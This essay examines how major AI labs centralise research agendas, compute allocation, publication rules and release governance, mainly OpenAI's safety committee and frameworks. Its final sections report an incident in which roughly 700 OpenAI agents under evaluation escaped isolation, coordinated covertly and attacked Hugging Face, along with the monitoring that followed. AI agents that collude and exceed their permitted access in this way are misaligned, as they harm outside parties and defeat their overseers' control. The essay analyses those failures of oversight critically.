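A market like this is an alternative to bargaining in pairs or having one manager allocate everything. Each researcher only has to look at the price, and nobody has to judge whose idea is better. Suppose 500 researchers share a cluster of 5,000 chips, and each gets ten credits a day. When all of them want chips, a chip costs one credit, so each researcher can afford ten. On a Sunday when only 100 want chips, the price falls to a fifth of a credit and each can afford 50.

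The market stops working when one project needs most of the cluster. A run on 4,000 chips would use up 400 researchers' credits every day for months, and they would all have to agree to do nothing else. Google could give the flagship project more credits, but whoever hands out the credits would then be setting the research agenda.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind backed fewer, larger projects. Ioannis Antonoglou told Bloomberg that he had ample computing power for his work on AlphaGo, the system that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. A lab whose leaders choose its projects can give the chosen ones plenty of resources.

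DeepMind's founders also wanted to keep Google from making decisions for them. They negotiated for years over a legal structure that would have given the lab more autonomy, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it. DeepMind had little to bargain with, since it had been losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year and its parent had written off £1.1 billion of its debts. Its sole owner could also refuse without losing the lab, whereas OpenAI could at least look for a second investor.

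DeepMind still had a good deal of real authority. Cai, in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, a Reuters report from August 2026, writes that the lab pursued a wider range of research than its rivals under its co-founder Demis Hassabis. He worked against some efforts that could have brought new revenue to Google's parent company, Alphabet, though his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. But he could protect long-term work only while Google's executives chose not to interfere, and ChatGPT gave them a strong reason to interfere.

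### What changed after the merger

Google merged the two labs under Hassabis in April 2023. He later said it was "getting complicated having two groups, especially given the amount of compute needed" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The merger was partly a decision about compute, because two labs that each train a flagship model need two sets of chips.

The Information counted about 5,600 people at Google DeepMind in September 2025, up from 2,500 two years earlier. Some of the growth came from teams that moved from elsewhere in Google, including the Gemini chatbot team. A lab of that size needs two to four layers of managers, as does OpenAI, with 4,500 people.

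Anna Goldie, who left DeepMind to co-found a start-up called Ricursive Intelligence, told Bloomberg that she no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission". She was probably exaggerating, because Alphabet has about 190,000 employees, and with ten full layers of managers, each manager would have only about three reports. But several of the people above her worked outside the lab, and some had other uses for the chips.

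Google's chips have to serve its search engine, its cloud customers and its researchers. Those customers include Anthropic and Meta, so DeepMind researchers may be competing for chips with rival labs. Alphabet's capital budget is about $180 billion a year, according to the podcast Cheeky Pint, but the company's executives still say they are short of compute. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, spends an hour a week allocating chips and knows how much compute each project and team uses, according to a summary of his interview on that podcast, *The history and future of AI at Google, with Sundar Pichai* (2026). Google says it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" that balances customers' needs with long-term research.

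Former Google researchers are more critical of the results. Andrew Dai wanted to build AI that understands images better, after Gemini failed to identify who was winning a board game. He concluded that he would never get enough chips for this at Google and left to found Elorian. He says Google still has a pool of compute for individual researchers, but it shrinks whenever the company trains a large model. In 2024, one such training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work. Researchers who want more chips therefore tend to pick short-term questions whose answers might be used in the next Gemini.

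Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, said that people who work on language models get compute, promotions and a share of the glory, while those who don't may get no chips at all. These incentives can steer researchers without managers having to forbid other work. But Google offered Goldie more compute to stay, which suggests that it can make exceptions.

Dai, Goldie and Antonoglou run start-ups that need to recruit from large labs, so they have an interest in making those labs sound slow. McGrath is chief scientist at another start-up, so he has an interest too. But their complaints match each other and closely resemble those of the OpenAI employees who spoke to the Financial Times.

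### One person with the final say at DeepMind

On August 5, 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced new leadership for Google DeepMind in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Hassabis became the lab's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over daily operations and reports to Pichai, but does not have the title of chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Pichai wrote in a memo that Kavukcuoglu's job covers "Gemini model development, Frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams" (quoted in 9to5Google, 2026). A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions at DeepMind.

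The announcement mostly made an existing arrangement official. Five of Cai's sources said Kavukcuoglu had taken charge of developing the models more than a year earlier. Hassabis had passed management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023.

Some engineers in London saw the change as a loss of independence. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three of them said power was moving to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. Google disputes this, and its spokesperson said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy over its research. Both accounts could be accurate for a while, because a lab can keep its formal autonomy but lose the people who used it. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, who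 had led Gemini's technical work, left on the same day. Three sources told Reuters that staff under some of the departing leaders had unusual freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini. Google did not immediately say what would happen to those projects.

According to two of Cai's sources, disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders and a shortage of compute had left areas such as coding with too few resources. Google had plenty of hierarchy, but apparently nobody below Pichai could settle these disagreements quickly. Giving Kavukcuoglu the final say addresses that problem. OpenAI did much the same when it put its products under Greg Brockman.

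Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, holds no executive title, yet one source told Reuters that he had used the implicit power of a founder to push resources towards particular areas, such as AI that improves itself. In April he urged hundreds of employees at a town hall to move faster. Because his authority is informal, a researcher whose project loses chips through his influence can't easily find a process for objecting. Jo Freeman described this problem in groups without formal structure, but it can also arise in a company with a very large organisation chart.

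### Does DeepMind still let researchers publish?

DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing papers in 2025. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that the Financial Times spoke to seven current and former scientists there. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), researchers now need several approvals to publish, and "strategic" papers on generative AI have to wait six months. Slashdot repeats one researcher's remark that they could not imagine the lab publishing the transformer papers "for general use now".

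A six-month delay is more serious for a paper on language models than for one on proteins, so the embargo has the greatest effect where the commercial value is highest. The approvals may matter more than the embargo, because if three reviewers each had to agree and each independently passed 80% of papers, about half would get through. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was changing its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

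### Are researchers leaving to get their freedom back?

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. In 2025, Meta hired three for each departure, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Anthropic hired 22.

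These ratios are a less reliable measure of happiness than they seem, because a lab that grows fast has to hire a lot. Zeki puts the annual growth of research and engineering staff at 152% for Anthropic and 27% for DeepMind. If 10% of the original staff left each lab in a year, Anthropic would need about 16 hires for each person who left and DeepMind would need about 3.7, even though people were equally likely to leave either lab.

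Zeki also reports a net loss for DeepMind in language models, since 19.2% of leavers specialised in them or in multimodal systems, compared with 15.6% of joiners. But DeepMind had two joiners per leaver, so for every 100 people who left, it would lose about 19 of these specialists and gain about 31, which would increase their number even as their share of staff fell.

Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI, so at least 60% chose a large lab that is also concentrating on a flagship model. Some surely wanted different work, but a researcher who mainly wanted to work without interference would have better options. Staff told Nolan that large cash offers and the chance to own shares before a stock-market listing were among the reasons people left.

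The evidence from the science side of DeepMind is also mixed. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, named 29 authors, 13 of whom have left the company. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had also reassigned most of the original authors within a year, some to Gemini. Others stayed in science, moving to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Alphabet's drug-discovery company. By Zeki's count, DeepMind is gaining specialists in robotics and in machine learning for science. It has become a worse place for open-ended research on general AI, but may still be a good one for long projects that its leaders like.

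### Meta turns FAIR towards its models

Meta hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, in 2013 to set up a laboratory called FAIR (later Fundamental AI Research). It worked rather like a university department, in that researchers chose many of their own topics and published freely, and LeCun kept his professorship in New York. In 2023, FAIR produced Meta's first Llama language model, which had 14 authors. Most left within about two years, some to found the French lab Mistral.

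Meta then began to organise its AI work around a single goal. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, created Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, in charge, as Fortune (2025) reports. FAIR became one part of it. Two months later, Wang split the organisation into four teams:

- TBD Lab, under Wang himself, trains the large language models.
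- FAIR does longer-term research.
- Products and Applied Research puts the models into Meta's apps.
- MSL Infra runs the infrastructure.

Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence* describes the split as a way to organise work around research, products and infrastructure. Most of Meta's senior AI leaders now reported to Wang, according to The American Bazaar. FAIR kept its name but was supposed to feed its work more directly into Meta's models, BTW Media reports. A FAIR researcher could still propose a long-term project, but her manager was also training the model that needed the same chips.

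In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the new organisation, including some at FAIR, but spared TBD Lab. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision, which used Fred Brooks's argument about pairs to justify layoffs. If the organisation had 3,000 people, cutting 600 would remove 20% of the staff and 36% of the pairs of colleagues. But FAIR researchers could reasonably have answered that most of those pairs never needed to talk.

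LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, announced his departure the following month. The 2025 reorganisation had placed a much younger executive above him, and he later told the Financial Times, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." He thinks language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he founded a company to build systems that learn how the physical world works. Like Jerry Tworek at OpenAI, he had a famous record and wanted to pursue an approach that his company's leaders did not favour.

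News reports in late 2025 said that Meta had also added a layer of review for FAIR's papers. So in the same year, the lab that had been most like a university lost some control over both its agenda and what it published.

Meta has made part of its organisation extremely flat. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that a new applied AI engineering group would have up to 50 people per manager. A manager with 50 reports who spent 20 hours a week on them could give each one 24 minutes. Measured by reports per manager and layers of management, the group is flatter than almost anything at OpenAI, but executives created it to support the superintelligence effort, and its engineers don't choose that goal.

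The centralisation may have helped Meta's models. In August 2026 the head of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, told Nolan that Google's best released model ranked behind Meta's on the company's main index. Meta also spent enormous sums on hiring and chips, so the structure explains at most part of this result.

### Anthropic's few large projects

Dario Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI after arguing with its leaders about how to build and sell models safely, and they started Anthropic in 2021 with the idea that research should be fairly directed. The company has long said in its job advertisements that it works "as a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts". It compares AI research to physics and biology, where many people often work on one big experiment, and says it values impact over smaller puzzles.

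Anthropic began with a narrow research focus, which OpenAI adopted only after several years. A researcher who wants to follow her curiosity might therefore find Anthropic less attractive than OpenAI was in 2016, but Anthropic's researchers also had less freedom to lose as the lab grew. Anthropic's long-running work on interpretability, or understanding what happens inside a model, shows that a directed lab can still support research whose benefits are distant if its founders care about the subject.

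Some projects do start with engineers rather than managers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, began as a prototype by one engineer, Boris Cherny, and became one of the company's most important products. In January 2026, Anthropic expanded a unit called Labs to try out experimental products, and its product chief, Mike Krieger, left that post to work there. Like OpenAI's "fractal startup", Labs is an attempt to preserve a small group's habits within a large company.

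Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Anthropic grew from about 300 people to 800 in the first seven or eight months of 2024, then deliberately slowed its growth. In February 2026 he said it had 2,500 people and that he spent at least a third of his time on its culture, including a talk to all staff every two weeks. He seems to be trying to get people to make similar choices without asking him. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss can safely leave more decisions to subordinates who share her goals.

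Anthropic's growth makes this difficult. At 152% a year, and assuming nobody leaves, about 60% of its researchers and engineers would have been there for less than a year, compared with about 21% at DeepMind. Newcomers need more help, so under Garicano's formula, with the same invented figures as before, one manager could support about nine people at Anthropic and 14 at DeepMind. Anthropic therefore probably needs more managers than a slower-growing lab of the same size.

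Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish work on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up the field. It publishes a great deal on safety and interpretability. Its stated reason for withholding work differs from DeepMind's, but Anthropic also benefits commercially when competitors can't copy its methods. Much less is public about how it divides its compute. Most of what is known about its organisation comes from its founders, its job advertisements and interviews with employees who are happy there.

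### DeepSeek and chips without permission

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money he had made from the hedge fund High-Flyer. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he described a lab without fixed roles. He said people bring their own ideas and divide up the work naturally, and anyone with an idea can use the training cluster without approval. Researchers can also recruit any interested colleague, he said, without departmental barriers.

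His example was multi-head latent attention, a technique that greatly reduces the memory a language model needs while it runs. It grew out of one young researcher's personal interest. DeepSeek then formed a team, which took months to get the idea working.

Liang also said in the interview that once an idea shows promise, DeepSeek assigns resources to it from the top, which makes his account more believable. Like the Codex teams at OpenAI, DeepSeek lets people start projects freely and then has someone choose which projects to support.

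DeepSeek could skip the approvals despite having far fewer chips per researcher than OpenAI. High-Flyer had acquired about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, which would be 67 each if 150 researchers shared them equally. By the earlier rough estimates, OpenAI had the equivalent of around 1,700 of the faster H100s per researcher in 2025, and its researchers still had to apply to use them.

The main project's share of the cluster and the number of people who want a large share at once probably matter more. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips for the main training of its V3 model, which took less than two months. A cluster several times that size leaves room for experiments most of the year. But if ten researchers each wanted 2,000 chips in the same week, they would need more than open access to decide who should go first.

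It is uncertain how much of this still holds. Liang gave the interview six months before DeepSeek's chatbot became world-famous, when the company had few users to serve. A former researcher told Reuters in early 2025 that Liang had given staff control and treated them as experts, which supports his account of the earlier period. There is little comparable evidence from 2026, so it is unclear whether a new employee can still take a thousand chips without asking. DeepSeek has continued to release model weights and detailed technical reports, so it has clearly kept its openness about results better than DeepMind has.

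### xAI, with few layers and one boss

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 others. In its job advertisements, xAI promises a flat structure in which everyone does hands-on work. In July 2025 Musk abolished the distinction between researchers and engineers, declaring that all technical staff were engineers and that "researcher" was a relic of academia. OpenAI had earlier blurred the same distinction by giving both groups a shared title.

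Sulaiman Ghori, an engineer, said on a podcast in January 2026 that the company had three levels: the staff, the co-founders and a few managers, and Musk. This is usually counted as one layer of management. With 1,000 engineers, Musk and each manager would need about 32 direct reports. Ghori also said that people could build an idea and show it to Musk the same day. He left the company soon after the interview appeared.

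With so few managers, xAI could act quickly on small things, but Musk could also change the whole company's direction by himself, and he has done so repeatedly. In February 2026, the month his rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, he reorganised xAI into four groups, one each for the Grok chatbot, coding, images and video, and a project to automate the work of software companies. In March he wrote that xAI had not been built right the first time and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. More than half of his co-founders had left by then.

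xAI is the closest of these labs to the hypothetical flat lab whose chief executive writes the project list. It has released the weights of some older Grok models but few research papers, and most public statements about how it works come from Musk. Its best model also placed ahead of Google's in Artificial Analysis's August ranking, so a structure that drives out founders can apparently still produce a good model.

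### What did small labs gain by staying small?

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which has one goal and no products. The company promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" in its founding statement. In early 2025, it had around 20 employees, few enough for everyone to talk to everyone else.

A lab without customers can also give nearly all its chips to research. Sutskever argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025 that this makes the gap with larger labs smaller than it looks, because they spend so much on serving users and separate product lines. He is right that it narrows the gap, but the $3 billion he said his company had raised in total is less than a third of what OpenAI paid Microsoft for research and development in 2025 alone.

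Founders who left Google value control over their chips as much as the number they have. Goldie says that Ricursive has about as much compute as Google offered her to stay. Dai says that once a start-up has paid for a year of compute, nobody can take it away halfway through. A researcher with a guaranteed 500 chips can plan a long experiment, while one who has 1,000 but could lose them when the next flagship run begins may prefer a short one.

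Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, shows how fragile the arrangement can be. The lab had raised about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI hired back two of the lab's co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, and a founding team member, Sam Schoenholz. At least two more researchers were leaving, and another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had already gone to Meta.

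At OpenAI, Zoph was to report to Fidji Simo, and Metz and Schoenholz to Zoph. Metz went from being a co-founder to having two managers between himself and Sam Altman, which suggests that freedom from hierarchy was not what he valued most.

Kahn and Goldman suggest several reasons that a small lab loses people:

- It can't match the cash that large companies pay, and its shares are riskier.
- It may struggle to get enough chips, because suppliers favour bigger customers.
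- Without a clear product, researchers may not know what they are working towards.

A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff said that the departures had more to do with money than anything else. The researcher also mentioned frustration over the product direction, but said the company had since dealt with it. Murati told her staff that she had fired Zoph for "unethical conduct", but Simo told hers that OpenAI did not share those concerns. The former researcher also suspected that Simo wanted to disrupt the start-up's fundraising.

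The departures therefore show that a small lab depends heavily on a few people, whom a larger lab can afford to hire away, but not that flat labs fail. When OpenAI loses three senior researchers, hundreds remain, while the same loss at Thinking Machines took away two co-founders in a day. Safe Superintelligence had a similar problem when Meta recruited its co-founder Daniel Gross. Having few managers doesn't protect a lab from such losses, and lacking a second tier of leaders may make them worse.

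Thinking Machines has tried to fix at least the shortage of chips. In March 2026 it announced a deal for at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems, due to start arriving in 2027. If it uses them to train a flagship model, it will have to decide how many to leave for everyone not working on that model.

### Which patterns can't be Microsoft's doing?

Google and Meta compete with Microsoft and fund their own research, but their researchers describe much the same change as those at OpenAI. Large projects need approval from people several levels up, work on the flagship model comes first, and a researcher with a different idea often has to leave to try it. So OpenAI did not need Microsoft's investment to change in these ways.

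The timing suggests that competition matters more than ownership, since executives seem to centralise decisions when their companies are falling behind. Google merged its labs within months of ChatGPT's release. Meta reorganised after its Llama 4 models disappointed people in spring 2025. Google gave Kavukcuoglu the final say when Gemini had fallen behind again, and Altman declared his code red when Gemini was ahead.

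Microsoft may still be indirectly responsible, because its money paid for the models behind ChatGPT, and ChatGPT started the race that changed Google and Meta. These cases also don't rule out commercial pressure in general as a cause, since both companies want revenue at least as much as Microsoft does. A large lab with no customers and no rivals would be a better test, but no such lab exists.

At both OpenAI in California and DeepSeek in Hangzhou, anyone can start a project, but leaders choose which ones to expand. DeepSeek is weak evidence about Chinese labs in general, because it is only one lab and most of the description comes from its founder. Labs differ more in how much they limit publication. DeepMind and Meta tightened their rules as competition grew, and Anthropic withheld some work early on, but DeepSeek still explains its models in detail despite facing the same rivals. Labs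 therefore seem to have more choice about secrecy than about whether to control compute centrally.

These are the latest answers for each lab. Where the evidence is older than 2026, the table gives its date.

| Lab | Who sets the agenda | Who allocates compute | People and layers | Who decides on publication | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Kavukcuoglu has the final say; Brin has informal influence | Pichai and senior leaders; a small pool for individuals | About 5,600 (2025); several layers | Several reviewers; six-month wait for some papers (2025) | Leaders, current and former staff |
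| Meta | Wang, under Zuckerberg | Little public detail; the flagship models have priority | Thousands; up to 50 people per manager in one group | Managers review FAIR's papers (2025) | Memos, press reports, LeCun |
| Anthropic | Founders, through a few large efforts; some prototypes from staff | Little public detail | About 2,500 (February 2026); internal levels | The company; it withholds much work on capabilities (2023) | Mostly leaders |
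| DeepSeek | Researchers at first, leaders once an idea looks promising (2024) | Open access at first, then leaders (2024) | About 150 researchers (2024); few layers | The company; it publishes detailed reports | Mostly Liang |
| xAI | Musk | Little public detail | About one layer (January 2026) | The company; few papers | Mostly Musk, one former engineer |
| Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever and a small team | The same people | About 20 (early 2025) | The company; almost nothing so far | Almost only Sutskever |
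| Thinking Machines | Murati and the remaining founders | Little public detail | Small; most staff share one title | The company; some papers and blog posts | Press reports, former colleagues |
| OpenAI | Chen and Pachocki rank about 300 projects | Chen and Pachocki within research; Altman and other executives between research and products | 4,500 to 7,000; probably two to four layers | The company; it keeps its main methods confidential | Leaders, current and former staff |

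## Who can stop a model release in a small lab and in a large one?

In a small lab, the founders can stop a release, and anyone else who wants to stop one has to persuade them. Large labs have written down who decides, and OpenAI also has a board committee that can overrule its chief executive. The committee has formally asked for a delay at least twice, but it relies on the company's staff to report problems. Before OpenAI's most serious incident so far, staff saw warning signs for about two months without permanently stopping the work.

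### Objecting in a small lab

A researcher in a lab of 100 who thinks a model is dangerous can tell the chief executive in person, but the chief executive can still release it. Sam Altman overruled most of OpenAI when he launched ChatGPT in 2022, although their doubts were about its quality rather than its safety. OpenAI's board had formal authority over him, but Helen Toner, a director at the time, said on *The TED AI Show* in 2024 that the board learned about the launch from Twitter.

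Anthropic made the opposite choice that year. It had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. Its founders could make this decision without a committee. In both labs, a few people decided whether to release, and a researcher who disagreed had no formal way to challenge them.

She did have some bargaining power, because a small lab can't easily replace someone who understands its training run. In a lab of 3,000 people, others can do her job, and if each manager has eight direct reports, there are three managers between her and the chief executive. A written procedure should make up for this by ensuring that her objection reaches somebody with the right to act on it.

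### The written procedures

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company last revised in April 2025, covers every frontier model it plans to release and some agents that only its own staff use. It tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" one could create a new kind of threat, and needs safeguards during development as well. The process has five steps:

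1. Staff test the model and write a report on its capabilities.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.
3. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision.

The advisory group has expertise but little independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, so a chief executive could decline to reappoint a member who seemed too cautious. Leadership also picks the chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. The group can't "filibuster", because leadership can decide without it.

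OpenAI can also loosen its requirements for releasing a model if a rival releases a similarly dangerous one without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and the board's Safety and Security Committee rank above the chief executive. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed so that its recapitalisation could go ahead, lets the committee halt a release even when the model is within the framework's thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The nonprofit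 must also notify the Attorney General before materially changing the committee's authority, so OpenAI can't abolish this check without notice, as it could an internal team.

In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. For deployment decisions, the new document refers readers to the older framework.

Anthropic has changed its rules more fundamentally. In its first policy, in 2023, it promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic will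 do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic has kept some commitments that apply only when it is confident its competitors are doing the same.

This is a fair argument about competition, but it makes objecting to a release harder. Under the old policy, an objector could point to a missing safeguard and say the company had promised to stop. Anthropic's new Risk Reports discuss whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and a chief executive can nearly always find benefits and may be under pressure to do so. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions that some investors wanted Dario Amodei to tone down his warnings about AI, although another Anthropic investor called them credible.

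Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its board. Staff could report breaches to the officer anonymously. Anthropic describes its current governance commitments as similar. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, according to the company's list of updates.

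At Google DeepMind, a forum called Launch Review approves model releases, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026). A separate council of Google's senior managers and Alphabet directors complements it. ConductAtlas' summary of the lab's rules, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, says an internal body must approve a written safety case before the lab can deploy a model broadly. The lab added a governance section to its rules in April 2026. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section thin and criticises the lab's reliance on its own judgement.

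| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Staff, with outside review of some reports | Staff, who prepare a safety case |
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group | Staff, through their reports | Staff, through the safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive or his designate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 version) | The Launch Review forum |
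| Who can overrule | The nonprofit's board and its safety committee | The board, whose majority the trust can choose | Presumably Kavukcuoglu and Pichai |

OpenAI's committee has the clearest right to stop a release against management's wishes. Anthropic's trust could in principle replace most of the directors, but that is a slow way to stop an imminent release. At Google DeepMind, Kavukcuoglu would be checking models whose development he runs.

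### When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman

Before 2023 OpenAI's board had an even stronger power, since it could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors used that power to dismiss Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Brockman.

Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Investors pressed for Altman's return too. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so many of them stood to lose a lot of money if the company fell apart.

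Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and no contractual right to choose its chief executive, but it didn't need either to influence the decision. The directors could have kept their formal authority, but over a company with almost no employees. They agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four who had voted against him lost their seats.

The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that trust had broken down and that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety. The dispute wasn't over a particular release, but some of the distrust did involve releases. In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey reports that Altman told directors that the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI shared with Microsoft, had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one.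 Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and OpenAI's directors learned of this when an employee mentioned it to one of them.

The safety committee's power to delay a release is narrower than the old board's power to dismiss Altman, but it is probably easier to use. Dismissing a chief executive is too drastic a response to most arguments about a model. Altman's dismissal threatened everyone's job and shares, so nearly everyone resisted it, whereas few employees would resign because a model came out two weeks late.

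### Has the safety committee stopped anything?

Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's safety committee. In November 2025 he wouldn't say whether it had ever halted a release (O'Brien, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, 2025). The committee had four members at the time, and Sam Altman had left it in 2024.

Kolter said more under oath in 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. Nobody has disclosed which models these were or what worried the committee.

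In Aghion and Tirole's paper, an uninformed boss can only approve what her subordinate proposes. Kolter's committee can instead delay a release informally by asking questions, because the AI model can't go out until someone answers. So even a committee that knows much less than the company has some real authority, as long as it knows enough to ask.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, doubts that the committee can do much more than this. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that they have any staff of their own. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026 it would name at least one more director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and had not done so by September. It had appointed two new directors to both boards, and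 each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The group is looking for faults, but these facts are easy to check, and it credits the committee for the delays.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating before release attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. They ran code on its servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot".

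Not For Private Gain's account, drawn mostly from OpenAI's own disclosures, suggests that staff had several chances to intervene:

- From May 12, agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages on an improvised board. A team noticed that month but didn't understand what it meant.
- On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
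- On July 4, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later.
- After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only once Hugging Face had made the attack public.

It is unclear whether anyone told Kolter's committee about the earlier signs. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation, but the right to stop a release is of little use if nobody tells the committee about a problem. If staff report only half of the serious problems they could have found, the committee can stop only that half, even if it acts on every report.

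The most promising change since then involves people much lower in the hierarchy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system for monitoring the company's training runs and evaluations. When the system detects a likely violation of an important security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

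In June the responders apparently needed a good reason to stop the evaluation, but under the new rule they need a good reason to let it continue. The rule also gives the decision to the people most likely to know what is going on, who don't have to find an executive in the middle of the night. But monitoring uses chips that researchers also want, adding roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, by OpenAI's estimate. The rule's wording, "expects", is also weaker than "requires", and a team that has paused an expensive run for several false alarms may hesitate to pause it again.

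OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. According to Not For Private Gain, it restarted that run on August 28. So the company's leaders can halt even their largest planned run when they are worried enough.

They did it without an updated framework, though. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model was Critical for cybersecurity. By then OpenAI had said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier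 AI training* explained that the company was still working on rules for the safety documents it thinks a lab should need before continuing a large training run.

Not For Private Gain is right that a rule written during an emergency is a weak check, because the people who want to proceed help write it. OpenAI would have found it hard to write detailed safeguards in 2025 for abilities that no model had, but it could have settled in advance who must agree before work on a Critical model continues.

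### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams?

The procedures all depend on staff who test models and report what they find. OpenAI has reorganised those staff, and the researchers who work on longer-term safety, again and again:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI sets up Superalignment, a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than they are |
| October 2023 | It announces the Preparedness team, to assess catastrophic risks |
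| May 2024 | Superalignment's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resign, and OpenAI dissolves the team |
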